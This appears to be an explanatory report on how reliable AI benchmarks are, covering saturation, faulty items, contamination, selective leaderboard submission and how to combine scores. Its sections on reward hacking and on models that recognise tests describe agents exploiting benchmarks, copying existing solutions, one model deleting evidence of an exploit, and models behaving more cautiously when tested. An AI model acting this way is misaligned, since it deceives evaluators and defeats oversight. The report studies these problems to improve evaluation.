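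Private test sets showed no benefit either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to settle the question. If two of the four had been saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%. Keeping test questions private can also keep them out of training data, which is a good reason to do it whether or not it delays saturation.

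### Comparing two systems item by item

A buyer who has narrowed her choice to two models doesn't need an index. If she can get the results for each item, she can ignore the items that both models got right or both got wrong, since these don't favour either model. Let a be the number of items that only the first model got right and b the number that only the second got right. If the models are equally good,

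(a − b)/√(a + b)

will seldom be above 2 or below −2.

Suppose the model with 95% got 475 of the 500 items right and the model with 93% got 465. If they disagree on 40 items, with the first model right on 25 and the second on 15, the value is 10/√40, or 1.6, and the lead may be luck. If they disagree on only 14 items, split 12 to 2, the value is 10/√14, or 2.7, which is fairly good evidence that the first model is better. The published scores are the same in both cases, so the buyer can't tell from them which case applies.

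Ten models make 45 pairs. Even if all ten models are equally good, about two pairs will pass this threshold by luck, so someone comparing them all should use a stricter one.

A reader who has only the overall scores can still work out whether the test is large enough to distinguish the two models. Assuming the models' results are independent, a test needs about 2,200 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 95% and 93%. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many items.

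### Ties below the ceiling

A benchmark can stop ranking the top systems long before they reach full marks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents (models that can use tools) can fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Its top ten agents solve between 76% and 80% of the problems, a spread of 3.6 points, down from 19.2 in September 2024. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found no significant difference between any two of them. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbours on the list is 1.4.

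Each agent still has room to improve, because the ten together solve 91% of the problems and each fails some that another can solve. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, to distinguish it from saturation near a ceiling. They note that a benchmark may start distinguishing between systems again after a technical advance.

Dong and colleagues think many ties come from pass/fail marking. In ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, each run gets a contest score, and these scores separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one group, even though nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two groups but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

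They recommend giving credit for how far a run gets. Let J be the quantity a task measures, such as how much faster a program becomes, J₀ a baseline and J₁ a human or expert reference. The score for the task is

log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If the baseline is no speed-up and the expert doubles the program's speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 1, one that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3. An agent that makes it a hundred times as fast also scores 3, which stops one task from dominating the average.

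This works only for tasks that measure a quantity. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line work, and 18 of its 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from three other agent benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail marking already separated the leading models, and did so better than the graded score.

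A tie may help a buyer because it lets her choose on price. Dong and colleagues could price four of the agents tied for the lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among those four.

### When saturation means that a task is solved

Saturation isn't always a fault. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid and well designed, several systems near its ceiling may have mastered the task. That is a good result, though people should then stop using the benchmark to rank those systems.

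Before concluding that a task is solved, a reader needs to know the benchmark's ceiling, which is the score a perfect model would get. It is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU in 2024 and found errors in 6.49% of its questions (cited in Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of those questions, it would score about 93.5%. Models scoring 93% and 95% would then both be at about the ceiling, and a score of 99% would be suspicious because the model would have to match many of the wrong answers in the key.

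The items also have to cover the task. A model that answers every question in a set about car insurance correctly may still mishandle claims for storm damage. Some jobs also need a much lower error rate than a benchmark can confirm. If a model makes no mistakes on 500 correct items, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60 wrong letters in every 10,000 sent to customers.

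Saturation also depends on which systems people compare. A test on which the five best models tie may still separate the small models that a company can afford, and it can still serve as a first screen.

### Whether the items are right

A benchmark that separates the systems is still no use if it marks correct answers wrong. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from the records of 12 open-source projects. An agent sees a description of a problem and has to change the code to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote to check their own solution. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

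OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found many faults despite this review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and at least 59.4% of the problems had material flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

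The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could fairly pass any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. But the ten agents that together solved 91% of the benchmark must have passed at least 35 of the 82, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering them.

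Sampling problems that models fail helps to find tests that are too strict, but mostly misses tests that are too lenient. Dong and colleagues report that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and between 10.8% and 23.2% for individual agents. Among the top 30 agents, this correction shrank the group statistically tied with the leader from 23 to five. It also reversed eight of 18 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise.

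In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to developers, but it withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 200 of the flagged tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Another review, which gave each flagged task to five software engineers, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

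Mathematics benchmarks have faults too. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43, so one wrong answer key there now moves a score by more than two percentage points.

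Wang, Bianchi and colleagues looked for faults much more widely, using an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. When people rechecked 56 of its major findings, they judged 73% fully right and another 18% partly right. The agent also missed 7 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had independently decided to fix. It therefore seems safest to treat the 25.7% as a rough figure.

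Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of some models. Some increase is expected because models fail broken tasks more often than sound ones. The changes in ranking matter more to someone choosing between models.

### Faults in marking and in the test environment

Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs or marks the tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that trailed an agent built for airline customer service by 13 points. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger marking, so the benchmark recorded about half of its attempts as failures without marking them. Marking those attempts by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap. Someone who trusted the leaderboard might have paid for a specialised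 agent that was no better than the general one.

Such errors don't affect every system equally. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) re-marked 4,320 recorded attempts by four agents, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points and the leading group changed, so a buyer can't correct the ranking by subtracting the same number from every score.

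Tasks can also break after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, although people had reviewed the tasks and tried to break them before release. In 43% of the faulty tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Others gave the agent too little memory or time.

The team repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings agreed closely (the rank correlation was 0.958), and the results fit the line

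new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would therefore typically score about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the line predicts and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. The repairs didn't help them, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard.

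Time limits are worth checking separately, because more than half of the failures on the repaired version were timeouts, and giving GPT-5.4 more time closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses. A company that can let an agent work overnight shouldn't reject one for being slow in a test.

### Which items to reread

A decision-maker can't reread 34,285 tasks, but she can estimate the share that are faulty from a small random sample. If someone who knows the subject rereads 50 randomly chosen tasks and finds ten faulty, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably between 10% and 34%. If he finds none, it is probably below 6%.

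To decide between two models, she should reread the items on which they disagree. Take the models that disagree on 40 items, split 25 to 15. Suppose that on eight of the 25 the answer key is wrong, and the second model's answer was the right one. Correcting the key turns the split into 17 to 23, and the second model takes the lead. Rereading 40 items is enough to discover this. Errors elsewhere in the 500 affect how good both models look, but rarely which of them looks better. (An item that both models failed can still hide a difference if the key is wrong and one of them was right.)

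It also helps to look at a few items that a weak model passed, where marking tends to be too lenient, and a few that every strong model failed, where it tends to be too strict or wrong. In one example from *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a task asked the agent to find whoever had the fewest overdue tasks, but the marking software left out people who had none, so an agent that correctly chose one of them got no credit.

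AI models can do this work cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models can audit 50 complex tasks for less than $15. The same kind of audit found 12 faults in the benchmark ScienceAgentBench, and its authors later confirmed them. People still have to review the findings. The insurance company could have a model flag suspicious entries among its 1,000 past questions and ask a claims manager to judge them. The manager could also judge 50 questions chosen at random, in case the model misses one kind of error entirely.

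### Contamination

A benchmark with correct items can still give a misleading score if those items, or close copies, were in a model's training data. The risk is high for SWE-bench Verified because its problems and their solutions are public, and many AI developers train models on the projects the problems come from.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning included information about this setting from a later version of the software.

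OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they couldn't have worked out. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original solution or specific wording from the problem. This is convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how many points each gained from this, and a model may also benefit from having seen a problem that it can't recite.

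An evaluator can write new items to estimate how much a model's score has gained from contamination or targeted training. Suppose Model A scores 80% on old public items and 65% on new ones. The new items may be harder, so she also tests an older model that finished training before either set existed. If that model scores 60% on the old items and 55% on the new ones, difficulty probably accounts for about five of the 15 points. The other ten suggest contamination, or at least training aimed at items like the old ones. The estimate is rough because harder items may not affect both models equally.

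Models can score lower on new test items and still keep the same ranking, as happened with ImageNet. The ranking is more likely to change when some developers have trained on the original test items and others haven't.

OpenAI suggests that benchmark authors prevent contamination by putting public copies behind a password and marking them with a distinctive string of characters, which developers can use to filter the copies out of their training data. The string helps only if developers do the filtering. Some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, keep adding new problems instead.

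### Selective submission

A developer can also get a misleading score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few developers test versions privately and withdraw the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the months before it released Llama 4.

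If all 27 versions are equally good and their ratings differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. A developer who publishes only that rating will therefore overstate the model's performance by about 20 points on average.

Real versions do differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score also finds a better model. If true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 28 points above the mean, and about half of that will be real. This is regressional Goodhart's law. The leaderboard could remove the half due to luck by discarding the votes the developer used to choose the winner and rating it only on new votes.

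Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test draws on the same kind of question, so the gain may not carry over to other uses.

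Private tests have benefits, as Singh and colleagues accept. Developers can learn how users respond to unfinished models, and voters can't favour a company they don't know is taking part. The organisers responded to some of the criticism before the paper appeared. After the team asked about unequal treatment in November 2024, they published a policy in December committing them to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say they still saw disparities. Several of the team work for Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because it enters its own models on the site, although many of their figures come from public data that others can check.

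"The Leaderboard Illusion", a paper about Chatbot Arena, recommends that leaderboards publish every score, including those of privately tested versions, and limit how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Until leaderboards do this, a buyer can ask the developer how many versions it entered and whether the version on sale is the one with the published rating. Chatbot Arena doesn't guarantee that they are the same.

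### Agents that score without doing the task

Agents act inside the computer systems that run the test, so some find ways to raise their score without doing the task. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that searches agent benchmarks for weaknesses of this kind. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how serious the problem is, because one flaw that affects every task can make every score doubtful.

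The study shows what an agent could do, not that published scores are false. Other evidence suggests that some agents do cheat, at rates that vary a lot:

- IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own records.
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hack in more than 30% of its runs, according to Wang, Li and colleagues.
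- Dong and colleagues found two such passes in 156 runs on Terminal-Bench tasks.
- Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied existing solutions, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Checking a particular score requires reading what the agent did. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, has AI reviewers read every run on its leaderboard, and people check each case the reviewers report. It counts something as an attempt to cheat only when the agent's commands show that purpose. It doesn't require a stated intention, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The published data list every attempt, along with 11 borderline cases that the reviewers decided not to count, so readers who disagree with those decisions can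 redo the count.

Reading the records works only if they are complete. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a case Anthropic documented in which its model Mythos Preview used an exploit and then deleted the evidence. Evaluators should therefore keep their records somewhere the agent can't change them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning about one SWE-bench problem included a remark that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This shows that a model can treat a task as a test without being told it is one, though the remark may have done no harm, since a programmer who expects tests will also try to pass them.

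How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the evaluation is for. A buyer testing whether a model can do a piece of work mainly needs it to try hard, and a model that recognises the test may well do so. But recognition can undermine a test of how carefully the model will behave when nobody is checking. For example, the insurance company's testers plan to spend a week trying to provoke false promises, and a model that recognises their messages as a test may be more cautious with them than with customers.

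The company can make test messages harder to recognise by copying the length, spelling and attachments of real messages, and by mixing the two together. Staff are already checking every reply for three months, so the company can compare how often the model makes false promises to real customers with how often it does so in the tests. If false promises are more common with real customers, even though the testers were trying to provoke them, the test results are too favourable. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because false promises may be too rare for either count to be reliable.

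Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests is also useful, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. If nobody can make the test realistic enough, the safest course is to treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as a real warning.

### Repairing or retiring a benchmark

Once someone finds a problem, the maintainers have to decide whether to repair the benchmark or stop using it. This depends mostly on whether they can fix the problem without building a new test.

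| Problem | Repair | Retire |
|---|---|---|
| Top systems tie well below the ceiling | Add items or attempts, or give credit for how far a run gets | When a new test would cost less than the extra items |
| Top systems tie at the ceiling and the items are sound | None needed | From ranking those systems; keep it as a first screen |
| Items or marking are faulty | Correct them and run every system again | When too few sound items remain to separate the systems |
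| Models have seen the items | Replace the items | When new items would come from the same public source |
| Agents can affect their own scores | Patch the benchmark, then attack it again | When the new attack succeeds because of the basic design |

Wang, Li and colleagues' results show why a second attack is necessary. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. After three rounds, it was below 10% on those four, and zero on two of them. Many of the others ran the agent and the marking software in the same place, which patches can't fix. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, uses such attacks during task development and patches or removes any task that an agent can pass by a shortcut.

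A bad repair can make a benchmark worse. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed fixes treated only the symptom, for instance by loosening the marking until a particular answer passed. Under their rules, the marking must accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject the rest. A known correct solution must also run reliably and be given at least 1.5 times the time and memory it needs. If a repair makes a task easier or harder, they record the change and don't adjust the task to restore the old pass rate, since that would mean designing the test around the scores they expected.

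Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, so the maintainers should give the repaired benchmark a new version number and report how far the corrections moved the scores, as WorkBench's maintainers do. They should also re-mark some attempts whose correct result they already know. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes a check that misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. A change that large should raise suspicion, but a similar three-point error could easily go unnoticed.

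Retiring benchmarks too readily is also a problem, because buyers can't tell how much better a new model is if every release comes with different tests. Dong and colleagues looked at the reports that seven laboratories published with 57 of their main models. In a typical report, only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous model.

People may also call a benchmark broken because they dislike its results. A developer whose model does badly has more reason to look for faulty items than one whose model leads. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to write down, when they design a test, the conditions for revising or retiring it. The insurance company could do the same for its 1,000 questions. It might correct the set and run every model again if more than 5% of a random sample turns out to be faulty, and write new questions if its two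 best candidates disagree on fewer than 20 questions. It should also keep a few hundred questions that it never sends to a vendor, so it can tell whether a later rise in a model's score extends to questions the vendor hasn't seen.

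## Combining measures into a suite

Even after dropping the saturated and faulty benchmarks, the insurance company can find far more tests than it needs. It has to choose a suite for each decision and a rule for turning several results into one action.

### Choosing tests that add something

A simple method is to list the questions behind the decision and pick the best test for each. Before adding another test, the head of customer service should ask what she would learn from it that she can't learn from the others. If she already measures staff time per reply, a benchmark of writing quality probably adds little, because staff spend longer on badly written drafts. A test for false promises adds a lot, because a false promise that staff overlook doesn't add to the time they spend.

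Using two measures for the same question may still be worthwhile. A second measure makes gaming harder, and it can reveal a fault in the first if it works differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings better than a shared concept did. Two multiple-choice tests may therefore agree partly because both are multiple choice.

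A decision rule fixed in advance should include how to combine the results. With five tests and a free choice of weights, a team can often find a weighting under which its preferred option comes out ahead.

### Why ten benchmarks can count as 1.2

Suppose a buyer averages ten benchmarks, and the scores on any two of them have a correlation r of 0.8 across models. (A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it is no help in a straight-line prediction.) If each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1, the average of n benchmarks has a variance of

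(1 + (n − 1)r)/n,

which is 0.82 for these ten. The average of m unrelated benchmarks would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10/8.2 = 1.2.

In this sense, the ten benchmarks carry about as much independent information as 1.2 unrelated ones. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Other formulas give somewhat different numbers. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use one called effective dimensionality. It splits the differences between models into unrelated components with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computes

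(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the differences, and n if n components matter equally. It is about 1.5 for the ten benchmarks above. For the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had six benchmarks and 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao got 1.7. Two of the six, MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Averaging all six therefore counted nearly the same thing twice. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) gives the same warning about benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world.

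Redundant tests can be useful if the buyer wants to measure what the ten benchmarks have in common, because averaging them cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. The common part accounts for 80% of the variance in a single benchmark and 98% of the variance in the average. But she can learn little about anything else from the average.

A correlation of 0.8 also leaves more room for surprises than it may seem to. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting them from another test leaves a typical error of

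10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points.

Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. If the buyer requires a score of 70, she can probably skip the test when the prediction is 90, but she should run it when the prediction is 74.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes choosing from 54 benchmarks one at a time, always taking the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the chosen ones. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, so the other 42 are not fully redundant and could still change a decision. The method can also pick a benchmark whose scores are mostly noise, because noisy scores correlate weakly with everything else. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compares several selection rules on 11 collections of scores. Rules that selected benchmarks representative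 of the others predicted missing scores best, and careful selection helped most when only a few benchmarks could be run.

### How far scores share a general factor

The largest attempt to combine benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models tested on more than one of them. A model gets a higher index if it does well on harder benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

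One number can summarise 41 benchmarks only if they mostly agree, and they largely do. In a smaller set of benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models to a single factor.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure for the data behind the index, about half the variance. The next component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

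The essay offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The difference matters to a buyer with an unusual job, because in a contingent world a high index is little evidence of how well a model will do work that no developer has trained for. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Until the question is settled, such a buyer needs to test models on the job itself.

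The general factor also looks stronger when the models differ a lot. Epoch warns that a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, which raises all the correlations. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each benchmark, which gives the correlation of 0.8 above. If general ability has half the standard deviation among the models on a shortlist, its variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the variance specific to each benchmark stays at 0.2. The correlation is then 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and ten benchmarks count as 1.8 instead of 1.2. In a more extreme case, Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. A buyer who drops tests because they are redundant across all models may lose the ones that would distinguish the models on her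 shortlist.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, studied how many benchmarks an evaluator could skip. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible scores, and built a program to predict the rest. Given a model's scores on five benchmarks, the program predicted the model's other known scores with a median error of 3.9 points. With five cheaper benchmarks, the median error was 4.6 points.

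This is accurate enough to help with a first screen, but not to choose between finalists two points apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also stress that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because the results may show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions. Their program assumes that a new model resembles earlier ones, and a test is most valuable when that assumption is false.

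### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If most capability benchmarks share a factor, a safety benchmark may share it too and add little to the suite. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 26 chat models. It computed a general capability score for each model from benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, then measured how strongly the models' rankings on that score correlated with their rankings on safety benchmarks, where higher scores meant safer.

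| Benchmark or metric | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

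For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks and advertise the gain as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. Ren and colleagues used two metrics on the same MMLU questions to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. Root-mean-square calibration error, which doesn't reward correct answers, had a correlation of only 0.20.

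If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability scores, people learn little from the benchmark that they couldn't have learned from the capability scores. The benefit can still be real, because users are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever made it improve. People also learn little extra from a benchmark with a strong negative correlation. Ren and colleagues say that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing, which seems right, but anyone who knows a model's capability score can predict its WMDP score fairly well. WMDP is most informative when a developer claims to have removed the dangerous knowledge, because the score should then be much safer than predicted.

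A larger, later study by Desai and colleagues partly confirms this result. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is nevertheless often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

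Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed weakly or not at all. Some may be poor tests, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things. In either case, one benchmark labeled "bias" doesn't cover the subject. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). A suite needs both tests, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on the first and a model that refuses nothing gets full marks on the second.

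*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one safety score can replace another when a developer chooses a model to act as an agent. It compared R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, with tests of how models behave as agents themselves. Models ranked very differently on the two kinds of test. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

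The study also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, scores for recognising safe records and avoiding harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven, it was at least 0.5 in either direction, so seeming redundant on a few models is not a good reason to drop a test.

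### Choosing benchmarks by the decisions they support

Correlations show which tests overlap, but not which ones lead to good decisions. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied this in *Signal and Noise* (2025). Developers who use benchmarks to choose training data often train a small model on each data set and compare the scores before they train a large model. Decision accuracy is the share of data set pairs for which the small models' benchmark scores fall in the same order as the large models' scores. Guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%.

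They expected decision accuracy to depend on two properties of a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar computing power;

noise = standard deviation / mean score, for one model's last few checkpoints (versions saved near the end of training).

Suppose the small models score between 40% and 50%, and a typical model's score varies with a standard deviation of one point between checkpoints. If the means are about equal, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. If the models instead scored between 44% and 46%, the ratio would be 2, and many pairs would be too close to rank.

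Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 data sets to check how well the ranking of models with 60 to 750 million parameters predicted the ranking of models with a billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with decision accuracy. Their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, so it accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

Evaluators can also use the ratio to improve a test. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The discarded subjects probably included some bad questions. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

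Changing the metric helped more. Small models solve so few of GSM8K's mathematics problems that their accuracy is mostly noise, and the scores of 150-million-parameter models predicted the order of the billion-parameter models only 46% of the time. When Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, that figure rose to 77%.

Averaging more tests did not always make predictions more accurate. With this second metric, the 60-million-parameter models predicted the larger models' order on ARC Challenge 94.5% of the time, but predicted their order on the average of all 30 tasks only 68.9% of the time.

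These results are about small models. Decision accuracy also compares a benchmark only with itself at a larger scale, so a spelling test might have perfect decision accuracy and still be useless to the insurance company. The company can still use the idea by running each finalist several times and leaving out any test on which scores vary as much between runs of the same model as they do between finalists.

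### Averages and minimum scores

Once the company has chosen its tests, the rule for combining their scores can affect which system ranks first. Suppose System A scores 95, 95 and 40 on three tests, while System B scores 75 on each.

| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.7 | 75 | A |
| Average with 40% of the weight on the third test | 73 | 75 | B |
| Harmonic mean, 3/(1/x + 1/y + 1/z) | 65.1 | 75 | B |
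| Minimum of 70 on every test | Fails | Passes | B |

An average lets a high score make up for a low one. This makes sense if three tests measure staff time saved on equally common kinds of question, because a minute saved on one kind is worth as much as a minute saved on another. An average is unsuitable if the third test instead measures how well the system avoids false promises, because explaining car insurance clearly to one customer doesn't make up for promising another a payout for flood damage that their policy excludes.

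A leads on the weighted average only if the third test gets less than about 36% of the weight, and equal weights give it 33%. Real rankings can be just as sensitive to weights. When Sha and Zhao gave the leaderboard's six benchmarks random weights, a different model came first 38% of the time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that giving its component benchmarks equal weight changed parts of its ranking. The company should have a reason for choosing equal weights, as it should for any others.

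The choice between an average and a minimum may matter less for most models. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests 26 models on long documents, combined three scores in several ways. The ordinary and harmonic means gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of at least 0.995. Ranking models by their lowest score gave a correlation of at least 0.945 with the harmonic-mean ranking.

The rule for combining scores matters when a model's scores are uneven. In Wang, Han and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.79 for recognising safe records, 0.94 for resisting instructions planted by an attacker and 0.42 for not completing harmful tasks. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.62, 0.92 and 0.60 on the same tests. Their averages are almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.71, but only Qwen would pass if the rule required at least 0.5 on each test.

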